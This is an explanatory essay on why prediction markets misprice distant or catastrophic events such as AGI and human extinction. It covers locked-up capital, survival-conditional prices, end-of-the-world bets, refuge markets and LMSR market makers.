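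This explains why nobody pushed the price lower, but not why anyone bought YES. Neyman doubted that the buyers were believers, jokers, or people who expected Polymarket to settle the contract wrongly. He preferred his friend Jesse Richardson's theory that they were betting that other traders would need cash.

Suppose a trader pays 97 cents in the spring for NO on whether Jesus will return. In November he sees a much better bet on the New York mayoral election, but his money is locked up. He sells his NO for 95 cents to someone who bought YES for 3 cents. She now holds both a YES and a NO, which Polymarket exchanges for a dollar. She has made 2 cents on a 3-cent stake, even though nobody has changed their mind about whether Jesus will return.

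Neyman found a precedent in the 2024 presidential election. In late October, a contract on Kamala Harris winning Kentucky, a safe Republican state, traded at about 0.3 cents. By election day it had risen to about 1.5 cents, because people who had bet against her wanted cash for other bets. Someone who bought YES in October could have sold for five times what she paid, even though Neyman put Harris's chance of winning the state at 0.1%.

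The evidence that this was happening in the Jesus market is indirect. A leading Manifold trader who said he knew the largest YES holders confirmed that the theory was part of the explanation. He said the other part was that Polymarket rewards people for posting offers. A commenter on Neyman's post explained that, for very low-priced contracts, people must post offers on both sides to qualify. Some people may also have bet because they found it funny. But if the cash theory is even partly right, the price of an unlikely event can rise because traders have become interested in an unrelated market. It would then be hard to tell whether a sudden increase in the price of an AI catastrophe reflected a higher perceived risk or new interest in political markets.

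### Paying traders to wait

The no-trade band exists because a YES and a NO together cost a dollar now and pay a dollar later. Another commenter on Neyman's post argued that the pair should cost less than a dollar. In the four-year example, YES is worth 4.3 cents today and NO is worth 81.2 cents, for a total of 85.5 cents. If an exchange sold the pair for that amount, traders could push each contract to its present value, and the price of YES divided by the total would equal the event's probability, 5%.

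Paying interest on the locked-up money has the same effect. The exchange charges a dollar for the pair, invests it at 4%, and pays the winner $1.17 after four years. A YES buyer then expects 1.17q, compared with 1.17p from investing elsewhere, so she expects to gain whenever the price p is below her belief q, and the band disappears.

The band disappears only if the interest matches the trader's outside return. If the exchange pays 4% and she could earn 10% elsewhere, the four-year band for a 5% event runs from 4.0 to 24.1 cents, compared with 3.4 to 35.1 without interest. Kalshi and Polymarket pay interest on a position's current market value, so, as Maresca points out, someone who buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents and sees the price halve will earn interest on $250 rather than $500.

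Antweiler proposed that the exchange should invest traders' cash in a diversified portfolio suited to each trader's risk tolerance. Commenters on Neyman's post suggested pricing contracts in Treasury bills or shares of a stock index instead of dollars. For example, Ana could stake 0.6 of an index share against Ben's 0.4, with the winner taking the whole share. Neither would miss out on a rising stock market while the bet was open. One commenter wondered whether contracts on advanced AI would trade at very different prices in shares and in Treasury bills. They might, since advanced AI could change what a share is worth.

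### Getting the money back early

A loan lets a trader keep her position and use the money elsewhere. Waiting then costs her the interest on the loan instead of the return she could have earned elsewhere. A professional who could make 20% a year elsewhere might correct a much smaller error if she could borrow against her contracts at 5%. A commenter on Neyman's post suggested that banks could lend against NO contracts on Jesus's return, which are nearly certain to pay. Contracts with an even chance of becoming worthless make poor collateral, so loans would help most when the probability is close to 0 or 1, where the bias is worst. Manifold has tried lending to traders, but Neyman thought this much safer with play money.

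Netting means that the exchange holds only as much money as a trader could lose. Suppose a trader bets against each of five companies being the first to reach an AI milestone, paying 80 cents for each NO contract. At most one company can be first, so at least four of the contracts will pay $1 each, and she is certain to get back the $4 she has locked up. An exchange that nets her positions can return the $4 immediately, but this generally isn't possible when the positions are on separate exchanges. Rothschild and Pennock note in *The Extent of Price Misalignment in Prediction Markets* that a trader who exploits a price difference between two exchanges has to cover the worst case on both. Netting also doesn't help someone who only wants to bet against one event.

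Traders can also sell before settlement. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander considers a bet on whether the world will warm by at least 2 degrees between 2021 and 2121. A buyer who expects rapid warming won't live to see the contract settle, but if the first few years support her forecast, she can sell at a profit.

This works only if other people will pay the higher price. *Arbitrage Chains* (Dow and Gorton, 1993) models traders who know something about a distant event but can't hold an investment until it happens. Such a trader buys only if someone else is likely enough to push the price up before she has to sell. Suppose the price is 20 cents, she has good reason to think it should be 40, and she needs her money back in a year. With a 3-cent spread and a 4% outside return, she needs roughly a one-in-five chance that another informed trader will move the price to 40 by then. But that trader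 has to make the same calculation about the next one, and so on until settlement. Dow and Gorton found that informed traders don't act until the event is close enough, so prices are inefficient.

### Chains of short contracts

Some people have proposed splitting a long contract into a series of short ones. *Iterative Prediction Markets* gives the example of a contract on whether anyone will discover faster-than-light travel before 2030. If YES trades at 10 cents with six and a half years to go, betting against it earns only about 1.5% a year. Each contract in the series would last a year and pay according to the price of the next one, except the last, which would pay according to whether the discovery happened. Nobody would have to lock up money for more than a year.

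But the contracts can have consistent prices and all be wrong. Suppose every contract in the chain trades at 20 cents, although the event has a 5% chance. This year's contract pays according to the price of next year's, which is still 20 cents, so a trader who bets against it earns nothing for being right. To profit, she has to keep betting until the last contract settles, which locks up her money for just as long as before. A reply in *Higher order forecasts*, a discussion of such schemes, points out that ordinary markets should already work like a chain, since anyone who expects the price to rise next week can buy now and sell then.

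Each contract in the chain has its own no-trade band, which limits how far traders will correct the last contract and, because others anticipate this, the earlier ones too. With a 4% outside return, nobody will correct the last contract until its price exceeds 8.7 cents. If traders a year earlier expect it to reach 8.7, they will tolerate 12.2 cents on their own contract, and the limits for the two years before that are 15.5 and 18.8 cents. An ordinary four-year contract has the same upper limit of 18.8 cents, so without interest the chain is no improvement.

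A contract on another contract's price also gives traders a reason to manipulate that price. Polymarket opened a new market on the return of Jesus for 2026, and YES again traded at about 3 cents. Gizmodo's *Checking in on Polymarket* (2026) reports that a second market then let people bet on whether that price would pass 5 cents by 17 February. Traders holding YES in the second market could profit by buying YES in the first, and the price climbed to 4.7 cents. The first market was large, with $45 million in volume by March, according to Fortune's *Betting on 5 minute swings on bitcoin price* (2026). Moving the price of a thin contract on a distant AI milestone would probably cost much less.

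## Theory: when the outcome changes what the winnings are worth

The no-trade band rests on the assumption that a dollar is worth the same to a trader whichever way the contract settles. That is doubtful for a contract on advanced AI, because the event might kill the traders, make them all rich, or wipe out their savings. Each possibility changes what they should pay for the contract.

### When extinction cancels the bet

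The stockbroker Art Cashin said that when he was 18, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, a rumor spread just before the close of trading that Soviet missiles were on their way, and he tried to sell but couldn't. In *Cashin on the Cuban Missile Crisis / North Korea* (2017), he recalls running to a bar to tell an older trader called Jack. In Benzinga's version, he learned to buy when the world is about to end, because it never does. Buying makes sense even if the world might end, because a seller who is right about the missiles won't be able to collect.

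To turn this into a price, let E be the event in the contract and X the extinction of humanity before settlement. Leave interest aside, and suppose that a trader would otherwise keep her money in the bank, where extinction would make it just as worthless. She can then ignore the outcomes in which everyone dies, because her choice makes no difference there. In the others, YES pays a dollar with probability P(E | not X), so that is the most she should pay. By Bayes' rule,

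break-even price = P(E | not X) = P(E)(1 − P(X | E)) / (1 − P(X))

This is the survival-conditional probability, the chance of the event given that the traders live to be paid.

Suppose there is a 40% chance that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, before the contract settles. If AGI is built, it has a 20% chance of killing everyone before settlement. If AGI isn't built, humanity survives. The chance of extinction is then 8%, the chance of AGI with survivors is 32%, and the chance of no AGI is 60%. The break-even price is 32/92, or about 35 cents, even if every trader agrees that the probability of AGI is 40%.

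Extinction affects the break-even price only if it happens before the contract settles. If the exchange pays out on the day AGI arrives and the AI kills everyone three years later, the winners have three years to spend their money, and the break-even price is 40 cents. If the contract can't settle until a fixed date years after AGI arrives, extinction is more likely to happen before the payout. Two contracts on the same event can therefore have different correct prices if their settlement rules differ.

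What the trader would otherwise do with the money also matters. If she would spend it on a vacation this year, betting means giving up the vacation, even if everyone later dies. Assume she values a dollar spent now as much as a dollar at settlement. A YES contract is then worth 32 cents to her and a NO contract 60 cents, so she won't buy YES above 32 cents or buy NO until YES costs more than 40 cents. This creates another no-trade band, 8 cents wide, equal to the chance of extinction.

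### What a dollar is worth to the survivors

Let w be what a dollar is worth to a trader after AGI, compared with a dollar if AGI hasn't arrived. Each outcome in which she lives to collect now counts in proportion to its probability and to the worth of a dollar in it:

break-even price = 0.32w / (0.32w + 0.60)

| Worth of a dollar after AGI, relative to no AGI | Break-even price |
|---|---|
| Half as much | 21¢ |
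| The same | 35¢ |
| 1.25 times as much | 40¢ |
| Twice as much | 52¢ |

An extra dollar might be worth less because AI has made everyone rich, or more because wages have collapsed and people have to live on their savings. So the price can be too low or too high, and it matches the true probability only if the extinction risk and the change in a dollar's value cancel out, as they do here when w is 1.25. Someone who sees a price of 35 cents, accepts the 20% risk of extinction, and knows only that w is between a half and two can conclude that the probability of AGI is between 25% and 57%.

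Even this range for w may be too narrow. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), a paper written mostly by AI agents under an economist's direction, models a sudden advance in AI that raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share, so the household's consumption falls by a quarter. The paper assumes quite strong risk aversion, with the value of an extra dollar proportional to consumption to the power of −4. A dollar is then worth about 3.2 times as much after the fall, which would raise the break-even price in the AGI example to 63 cents. If the household had kept its share, its consumption would have risen by half, a dollar would be worth about a fifth as much, and the price would be less than 10 cents. With log utility, the two prices would be 42 and 26 cents. AGI is equally likely in all four cases, and the two prices in each pair differ only because the gains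 are divided differently.

These differences also give people a reason to trade even when they agree on every probability. A translator who expects AGI to take her job might pay up to 52 cents for YES as insurance, and an investor who expects it to make him rich might sell YES for anything above 21 cents. The price would then depend on how much money translators and investors bring to the market. Such people could be some of the hedgers that distant AI markets lack, but anyone who wants to hedge against AGI can already buy shares in AI companies, which are much easier to trade.

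Share options raise the same difficulty, because an option that pays in a crash pays when investors most need the money. *The Physical Crash Frontier* (2026) describes option prices as state prices. A state price is what people pay today for a dollar in one particular outcome, so it reflects both how likely that outcome is and how much a dollar would be worth to them in it. To separate the two, the paper assumes an investor who holds the whole market and has a risk aversion of two, which makes a dollar worth four times as much to that investor if the market halves. Suppose the market will either halve or stay flat, and reading option prices as probabilities gives a 10% chance that it halves. Under the paper's assumptions, the actual probability is less than 3%.

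This correction is possible because the market index shows roughly how much poorer a crash would make investors. Nobody has a comparable measure for AGI. *Historical Developments in Probability Measures for Asset Pricing* (2026) notes that event contracts create partial state prices for risks that people couldn't trade before. But it lists AI among the risks that people can often hedge only in part, and it considers it unrealistic to expect a unique set of risk-adjusted probabilities for such risks.

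### Who pays, and in what currency

Surviving traders also need the exchange to pay them. In March 2013 Intrade, a Dublin prediction market, shut down without notice, closed all contracts at their current prices, and froze withdrawals. A trader who had paid 40 cents for a contract she thought was worth 60 might be credited with 40, even if the event later happened.

*A Prediction Market Mystery* (Sethi 2013) explains that this shouldn't have been possible, because an exchange bears no risk as long as it keeps traders' stakes safe and separate from its own money. Sethi guessed that Intrade hadn't done so. An audit found $2.6 million in suspicious payments to Intrade's founder, and the company asked customers to accept half their money back for the time being.

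If default is equally likely whichever way a contract settles, YES and NO lose the same fraction of their value, which discourages trade but doesn't favor either side. The price becomes biased when the event makes default more likely. Suppose a catastrophe has a 5% chance, and the exchange would fail to pay 40% of the time after a catastrophe but only 2% of the time otherwise. The break-even price of YES is then 3.1 cents instead of 5. This is an example of what people in finance call wrong-way risk. *Wrong way risk*, an entry on the trade site Risk.net, describes it as default risk and exposure increasing together. Homeowners take the same kind of risk if they buy earthquake insurance from a company whose assets are all on the same fault line as their house.

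Even if an exchange keeps traders' dollars safe, the event can reduce what those dollars buy. If the event doubles consumer prices, each dollar of winnings buys half as much, which halves w. An Australian might expect his country to fare well in a nuclear war, but he has little reason to bet on the war if the contract pays in US dollars. Comparing contracts in two currencies can show how large this effect is. For example, insurance against a default by a eurozone government costs more when it pays in dollars than when it pays in euros, because traders expect the euro to fall if the government defaults.

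Some bets avoid part of the problem by settling only after AGI has arrived. In *Bets on an Extreme Future*, Fox announced a bet with the economist Robin Hanson on whether the first AGI to dominate would be based on emulations of human brains. The bet settles once AGIs control more computing power than humans do, counting human brains as computers. The loser owes whatever $3,000 invested in a fund like the S&P 500 is worth by then, and the bet is void if its terms no longer make sense. AGI will have arrived whoever wins, so its effect on the value of money favors neither side unless the two kinds of AGI would affect the economy differently. A contract on which kind of AGI comes first should therefore be less biased than one on whether AGI comes at all.

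### Why no price can show the chance of extinction

If the contract is on extinction itself, P(X | E) is 1 and the break-even price is zero, whether the true chance is 1% or 90%. Traders can collect a payout only if they survive, in which case NO wins. A trader might still buy YES hoping to sell it after a scare, or to NO holders who need to free up cash, as people may have done in the market on Jesus's return.

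In practice the price can stay above zero, because traders have to tie up money to correct it. With four years to settlement and a 4% annual return available elsewhere, nobody gains by buying NO until YES costs more than 14.5 cents. A price of 10 cents would therefore be consistent with any belief about extinction.

Contracts on events that affect the chance of extinction have some of the same problem. A war over Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips, would probably delay AGI. Suppose the chance of war this year is 9%, and the chance of extinction this year is 3% overall but only 0.2% if there is a war. A contract on the war would break even at 9.3 cents, only slightly above the war's true probability of 9%.

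The difference can matter over a longer horizon. Suppose a strict AI safety law has a 30% chance of passing before 2035, and the chance of extinction by then is 20% overall but 5% if the law passes. A contract that pays $1 if the law passes then breaks even at about 36 cents. This price overstates the law's chances because people who survive to collect are more likely to live in a world where it passed.

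Even the direction of this bias can be uncertain. A law might pass because governments are cautious, or because an AI has just done something terrifying, in which case its passage could be a sign that extinction is more likely. Some people who fear AI have suggested betting that protective laws will pass, since they would be more likely to live to enjoy the winnings if the laws did pass. But those who want money in order to reduce the danger might value it most when the political fight is close, and much less if a strong law has passed or no law has a chance, so it isn't clear which side they should bet on.

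### Paying the pessimist first

A YES and a NO contract together are a promise to pay a dollar at settlement. The more likely someone thinks extinction is, the less she should value that promise today. An optimist can therefore bet against extinction by paying a pessimist now in return for a larger payment later.

The economist Bryan Caplan made a bet of this kind in January 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who fears that advanced AI will end the world. Under the terms published by Caplan (2017), Caplan paid $100 at once, and Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that nobody controls hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. For the purposes of the bet, the world hasn't ended if biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface.

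Doubling one's money in 13 years requires a real return of 5.5% a year, and Caplan saw the deal mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below that. The economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. Yudkowsky said the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong belief. He had just lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, while Caplan had won all of his, and Yudkowsky wanted someone with Caplan's record to bet on human survival.

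Greg Colbourn, an investor who puts the chance that AGI would cause a catastrophe at about 90%, accepted much worse terms. In 2024 a supporter of animal charities gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. In return, Colbourn will pay €20,000 plus inflation to the supporter, or to a charity of the supporter's choice, if he or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027. The real interest rate is about 21% a year. Caplan (2026) reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that Colbourn has since made a similar bet with him, receiving $250 up front in return for $500 plus inflation at the start of 2030.

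If Colbourn valued a euro equally in 2024 and 2027, the €10,000 bet would break even for him at a 50% chance of extinction. He put the chance slightly below that, but thought PauseAI could do far more good with the money in 2024. The supporter expected a real return of 5% a year on shares, so he needed to receive only 60% of the promised repayment for the bet to be worthwhile.

Extinction would also cancel an ordinary loan, so the bet makes financial sense for Colbourn only if he can't borrow more cheaply. He said he could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10% a year. At that rate he would owe about €14,200 at the end of 2027, instead of €20,000 plus inflation. But he worried that the interest rate might rise or that he might lose his collateral, and banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no steady income. His main motive was to show publicly that he took the danger seriously.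 That gave him a reason to accept bad terms, so the interest rate he agreed to isn't a reliable measure of his beliefs.

Caplan argues that people who really expected AI to kill everyone would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, and says he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. That is weak evidence about what they believe, because few lenders let people borrow much more than they own, and someone who gives humanity a 50% chance of surviving until 2030 has good reason to avoid bankruptcy in case it does.

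Money can also lose its value to a pessimist long before anyone dies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, put a 50% chance on reaching a point of no return by 2030, after which money would be worth almost nothing to him. In *How can I bet on short timelines*, he wrote that even a bet paid up front would be worse for him than a low-interest loan, and that he didn't need more money anyway. He suggested instead that people who expected AGI later act on his forecast for five years, after which he would act on theirs.

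The optimist also has to worry about being repaid. Econlib (2012) proposed selling "uninsurance", a policy that pays only if disaster doesn't come. It identified the seller's trustworthiness as the main obstacle and relied on lawyers and insurance companies to solve this. But a sincere pessimist is an especially bad credit risk, which is another case of wrong-way risk. He owes money only if the world doesn't end, and by then he may have spent everything because he expected it to.

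Collateral protects the lender but can make the bet pointless. If a pessimist has to lock up €20,000 to receive €10,000, he has less to spend before the end than if he hadn't bet. A house works better as collateral, because he can live in it or rent it out in the meantime. Colbourn was willing to bet up to $250,000 and sell his rental house if he lost, but he had heard that a contract using the house as security probably wouldn't be enforceable.

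In 2007, Yudkowsky proposed a market in prepaid bets. For example, someone who expected an apocalypse in 2030 would pay an ounce of gold a year until 2020 to someone who expected it in 2020. If the world still existed in 2020, the payments would reverse, at two ounces a year. Hanson objected that the market would only reproduce interest rates, which combine the chance of disaster with people's preference for having things sooner, and Yudkowsky came to agree. An elderly hedonist without heirs would take money now and promise to repay it in 2030, whatever he thought about AI. Bond markets already combine these motives, with far more money at stake.

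### Tickets to a refuge

In *Refuge Markets*, Hanson proposes trading tickets to a shelter, which would stay valuable almost until disaster struck. He imagines a shelter in a mine, stocked with years of food and power, for forty hunter-gatherers or subsistence farmers, ten technical experts, and thirty amateurs. Each ticket would be for an amateur's place on a particular future date, and its price would rise with the chance of a disaster that the shelter could protect against.

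The price would also depend on interest rates and on how rich people were. To correct for this, *Compare Refuge, Resort* suggests building a resort next to each refuge, with similar living conditions but little protection. The number of resort tickets needed to buy one refuge ticket would indicate the danger. Hanson estimated that a $2 million shelter could support 36 people for four years, at less than $14,000 per person per year. Other people would have to subsidize the refuges and the market to get the information.

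Let d be the chance of a disaster while the ticket is valid, and V the number of ordinary resort stays that a place in the refuge would be worth if disaster struck. For small d, a refuge ticket should cost roughly 1 + dV resort tickets. If it costs 1.5 resort tickets, d is 0.05% when V is 1,000 and 0.005% when V is 10,000. Nobody knows V, so we can't calculate d from the price ratio alone. But if V stays the same and the ratio rises from 1.5 to 2, the chance of disaster has doubled.

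Comparing ratios could therefore be more useful than looking at the ratio on any one date. Hanson gives the example of a program to cool the climate, with some tickets valid only if the program went ahead and others only if it didn't. If refuge tickets traded for fewer resort tickets when both depended on the program going ahead than when both depended on it not going ahead, traders would seem to think that the program made a disaster less likely. This again assumes that the program doesn't change V, though it might, by affecting the sort of world the survivors would come out to.

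A reader of Hanson's proposal objected that if the United States and Russia were about to break off relations, the powerful would confiscate the tickets. Hanson later argued that the prices would be useful as long as the refuge had a substantial chance of honoring its tickets. He said comparisons between policies would go wrong only if the policy affected that chance. He also suggested selling each place in the refuge several times, at different levels of priority, in case some ticket holders couldn't get there.

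These answers are reasonable for a pandemic or a nuclear war, but don't help much with AI. Fox points out that tickets are useful only if people can reach the shelter in time and it can protect them. An AI capable of killing everyone on the surface could probably find eighty people in a mine. If traders believed this, V would be zero, and refuge and resort tickets would cost the same however likely the catastrophe was.

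*Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* also argues that traders who overestimate the risk of extinction gradually lose their money, while those who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster happens. The post suggests trading contracts on near misses instead, such as a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, a conventional war between nuclear powers, or the rate of biotechnology accidents. These events are survivable and happen repeatedly, so traders who err in either direction would lose money. But somebody would still have to estimate how often a near miss turns into extinction, and no contract can settle that question. This is one reason to consider methods that score forecasters without waiting for an outcome.

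## Theory: what an automated market maker does with a subsidy

If nobody will post offers on a question, a sponsor can fund an automated market maker, a program that quotes a price by formula and accepts every trade. Traders then never have to wait for someone with the opposite opinion. The sponsor supplies the money and expects to lose some of it to better-informed traders. Robin Hanson invented the standard formula, the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), and analyzed it in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007).

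### How the LMSR sets a price

The program keeps count of the contracts that traders hold. Let q_i be the number of contracts on outcome i. A yes-or-no question has two outcomes, YES and NO. The program calculates

C = b ln(Σ exp(q_i / b))

where b, the liquidity parameter, is a dollar amount that the sponsor chooses. A trader pays the difference between C after her purchase and C before it. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) describes C as the money stored in the market maker. The price of a tiny additional purchase on outcome i is the slope of C:

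p_i = exp(q_i / b) / Σ exp(q_j / b)

These prices always lie between zero and a dollar and add up to a dollar. In a yes-or-no market, moving the price of YES up from p to p′ takes

b [ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) − ln(p / (1 − p))] contracts, at a total cost of b ln((1 − p) / (1 − p′))

Suppose b is $1,000 and nobody has traded yet. YES costs 50 cents, and C is 1,000 × ln 2, or $693. Ana buys YES until the price reaches 60 cents. She gets about 405 contracts for $223, an average of 55 cents each, because the price rises as she buys. If b were $10,000, she would need ten times as many contracts and ten times as much money to move the price that far. A larger b therefore makes a market less thin.

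A larger b also raises the sponsor's maximum loss, which is b ln n when all n outcomes start at the same price. If b is $1,000, the maximum is $693 with two outcomes and $2,303 with ten. The sponsor loses this much only if traders push the price of the winning outcome almost to a dollar.

The limit on the sponsor's loss is higher if the market opens at a low price and the unlikely event happens. If YES opens at 5 cents and pays out, the sponsor can lose up to b ln 20, or $2,996. If NO pays out, the sponsor can lose at most $51. If 5% is the right probability, the probability-weighted average of these two limits is $199, less than a third of the maximum loss for a market that opens at 50 cents.

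*Carroll Mechanisms* treats C at the opening as the most the sponsor can lose, but warns that this rule can fail if any starting quantity is negative. For example, an operator could open the market at 5 cents by setting the YES count to −2,944 and the NO count to zero. C would then be $51, but the sponsor could lose $2,996.

### What the subsidy buys

Hanson built the LMSR from a proper scoring rule, which is a formula for paying a single forecaster so that she maximizes her expected payment by reporting what she believes. One such rule pays a fixed amount plus b ln(r), where r is the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. Hanson's design lets anyone replace the current report. The newcomer receives the payment for the new report and pays the previous forecaster what is owed for the old one.

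Changing the report this way is the same as trading with the LMSR. Suppose three people trade in the market, with b set to $1,000.

| Trader | Moves the price | Profit if the event happens | Profit if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50¢ to 60¢ | $182 | −$223 |
| Ben | 60¢ to 45¢ | −$288 | $318 |
| Chloe | 45¢ to 70¢ | $442 | −$606 |
| Total | 50¢ to 70¢ | $336 | −$511 |

The sponsor pays $336 if the event happens and gains $511 if it doesn't. These amounts depend only on the first and last prices, so the sponsor pays nothing extra when traders move the price back and forth in between. If 70% is the right probability, the sponsor's expected cost is $82.

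Ana believes 60%, so she expects to gain 60% of $182 minus 40% of $223, or about $20. In general, a trader with belief q who moves the price from p to q expects to gain

b [q ln(q / p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))]

The expression in brackets is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the trader agrees with the price, and it grows faster than the error she corrects. A trader who rightly moves the price from 50 to 60 cents expects to earn $20, while one who rightly moves it from 50 to 90 expects $368. The subsidy therefore pays traders for the information they add, at a rate set by b.

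Like any subsidy, this payment gets around the no-trade theorem. The market also works with only one trader, in which case it is a scoring rule for her forecast.

An LMSR can also cover combinations of events. A sponsor might want to know the chance of an AI milestone by 2030, the chance of a safety law by then, and how much the law would change the chance of the milestone. Hanson showed that, for a given b, the maximum expected cost of a market on every combination is no higher than that of separate markets on the basic questions. A bet on the milestone conditional on the law passing also leaves the estimated chance of the law unchanged. However, updating the prices can become computationally impractical when there are many questions.

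### How large should b be?

A reward of $20 won't pay for much research. Suppose an analyst can spend $500 on a study that will move her belief from 50% to either 60% or 40%. For her expected trading profit to cover that cost, b has to be about $25,000, which exposes the sponsor to a loss of up to about $17,000.

This calculation assumes that she moves the price all the way to her belief. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) explains that a trader does this if she is risk-neutral (she cares only about expected winnings) and myopic (she considers only the profit on her current trade). A strategic trader might hold back information or bluff. A cautious trader will stop before the price reaches her belief, and a larger b can then make the price less accurate.

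*A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets* (Dudík, Rogers and colleagues, 2017) splits the error in a price into three parts, using a model in which traders dislike risk. Sampling error comes from having a limited number of traders with imperfect information. Market-maker bias is the gap between the price traders would reach among themselves and the price they reach with the market maker. Convergence error is how far the price still has to move before it settles. For small values of b, the bias grows roughly in proportion to b.

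In this model, an LMSR affects the final price in the same way as an extra trader who believes the opening price and never learns anything. The final price is a weighted average of this imaginary trader's belief and the real traders' beliefs, in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), rather than percentage points. The imaginary trader's weight is b, and the real traders' weight is their combined risk tolerance, a dollar amount that measures how much they are willing to bet on a given disagreement.

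Suppose everyone who trades believes the event has a 10% chance, their combined risk tolerance is $4,000, and the market opens at 50 cents. The price settles at 14.7 cents if b is $1,000 and at 25 cents if b is $4,000. With the larger b, the sponsor has paid for a deeper market and got a price further from what traders believe, because a few cautious traders won't take on enough risk to move the price the rest of the way.

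A smaller b reduces this bias but makes the price jump toward the belief of whoever traded last, so the price takes more trades to settle. Dudík and colleagues give formulas for balancing the two errors, but using them requires knowing the traders' beliefs and attitudes to risk, which a sponsor usually doesn't know. The safest precaution is to open the market at the sponsor's best estimate, which Hanson recommends anyway because it minimizes the expected cost.

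Traders also have little incentive to correct an overpriced contract on a rare event. *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* (2025) points out that the cost of moving an LMSR price grows without limit as the price approaches zero or a dollar. With a b of $1,000, a trader who wants to push a catastrophe contract from 1 cent to 0.1 cents has to spend $2,303 on NO contracts, and can make a profit of only $9. That is a return of 0.4%, even if she is certain to be right. Raising b increases the spending and the profit in the same proportion, so the return stays the same.

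### Why a larger b doesn't free locked-up money

The same thing happens at ordinary prices when settlement is far away. Suppose the market on Ana's question settles in four years, and she could earn 4% a year elsewhere. She thinks the probability of YES is 60%, and YES opens at 50 cents.

If she pushed the price to 60, she would spend $223 and expect to receive $243. But $223 in Treasury bills would grow to $261. She therefore stops much earlier, at the price where one more contract would do no better than Treasury bills:

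stopping price = 0.60 / 1.04⁴ = 51.3 cents

The parameter b determines how many contracts Ana can buy before the price reaches 51.3 cents. It doesn't appear in this formula because it changes her profit and her locked-up money by the same factor.

| b | Price where Ana stops | Money she locks up | Expected gain over Treasury bills after four years | Sponsor's maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 51.3¢ | $26 | $0.39 | $693 |
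| $10,000 | 51.3¢ | $261 | $3.88 | $6,931 |
| $1,000,000 | 51.3¢ | $26,103 | $388 | $693,147 |

This assumes that Ana is risk-neutral, has enough money, and holds her contracts until settlement. If she dislikes risk, she buys less, and if she expects to sell at a higher price before settlement, she might buy more.

A large enough b can still make research worthwhile for an analyst. In the four-year market, covering the $500 study would take a b of about $1.5 million, roughly 60 times as much as before, and would put over $1 million of the sponsor's money at risk. Even then, if the study moved her belief to 60%, the price would stop at 51.3 cents and reflect little of what she had learned.

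The problem is worse if the market opens at 55 cents, because that price is already inside the no-trade band and Ana doesn't trade, however large b is. The market would keep displaying the sponsor's own guess, which a visitor could mistake for the combined estimate of many traders.

Paying traders interest works better. According to *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets*, in July 2026 Polymarket offered 3.25% a year on eligible positions in some long-dated markets. If an LMSR market added interest at that rate to the dollar it paid on each winning contract, Ana would stop buying at 58.3 cents instead of 51.3. The operator could earn the interest by investing the traders' stakes and the sponsor's deposit. So for a distant question, a sponsor should make sure that traders earn a reasonable return while they wait before spending money on a larger b.

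### What later designs repair

Later designs address other weaknesses of the LMSR. One is that the operator must choose b before anyone knows how much trading there will be. Othman, Sandholm and colleagues (2010) let b grow with the number of contracts outstanding. If b is 5% of that number, it is $10 in a market that starts with a count of 100 YES and 100 NO, and $1,000 in a market with 10,000 of each. The first traders can therefore move the price a long way with little money, while later traders need much more to move it as far.

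The program also charges a markup. In this example, YES and NO cost about 53.5 cents each when they are equally likely, a total of $1.07. With enough trading on both sides, the market maker can make a profit whatever the outcome. The blog Bayesian Investor compares this to a profit-seeking human, who would offer little at first and more as profits come in. But a market that attracts few traders stays shallow, and the markup discourages people from correcting small errors in the price. This design is better for a sponsor who doesn't know which of many questions will become popular than for one who wants an answer to a particular unpopular question.

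Constant-product pools are easier to understand and to fund. A sponsor who deposits $1,000 gives the pool 1,000 YES and 1,000 NO contracts. The pool keeps the product of the two numbers constant, and the price of YES is the number of NO contracts divided by the total. Suppose Ana pays $225 for YES contracts. The pool turns her money into 225 contracts of each kind, keeps the NO contracts, and gives her enough YES contracts to restore the product. She gets 408, and the price rises to 60 cents. An LMSR with a b of $1,000 would give almost the same result.

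The sponsor can lose the whole $1,000, compared with $693 under the LMSR, but doesn't have to choose a parameter that is hard to interpret. Other people can add money to the pool too. *Decentralized Prediction Markets and Sports Books* (2023) proposes trading fees to compensate them. They need compensation because, as the price approaches zero or a dollar, traders take the winning contracts out of the pool and leave the losing ones.

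An automated market maker's price changes only when somebody trades, so when news arrives, a fast trader can buy at the old price and profit at the pool's expense. The pool's loss is largest when the contract's true value is volatile, which depends on the current odds and the time left. In a contest decided by 1,001 coin flips, for example, one flip hardly matters early on, but it can decide everything if the score is nearly even at the end. *pm-AMM* (Moallemi and Robinson, 2024) describes a market maker meant to spread these losses more evenly.

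Their design is for events of this kind, where a running score determines the outcome. It puts more liquidity near 50 cents and less near the extremes, so that the pool loses the same fraction of its value at every price. In their model, that fraction rises as settlement approaches, from 5% a year with ten years to go to 50% a year with one year to go. A second version therefore withdraws money over time, and has half its original liquidity left when a quarter of the time remains.

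An election or a basketball game fits this model fairly well, but Moallemi and Robinson say that a one-time surprise, such as an earthquake before a given date, doesn't. Many AI contracts are more like the earthquake contract, since a breakthrough or an accident can change the price overnight. The design also provides the least liquidity at extreme prices, where someone who wants to distinguish a 1% risk from a 5% risk needs it most.

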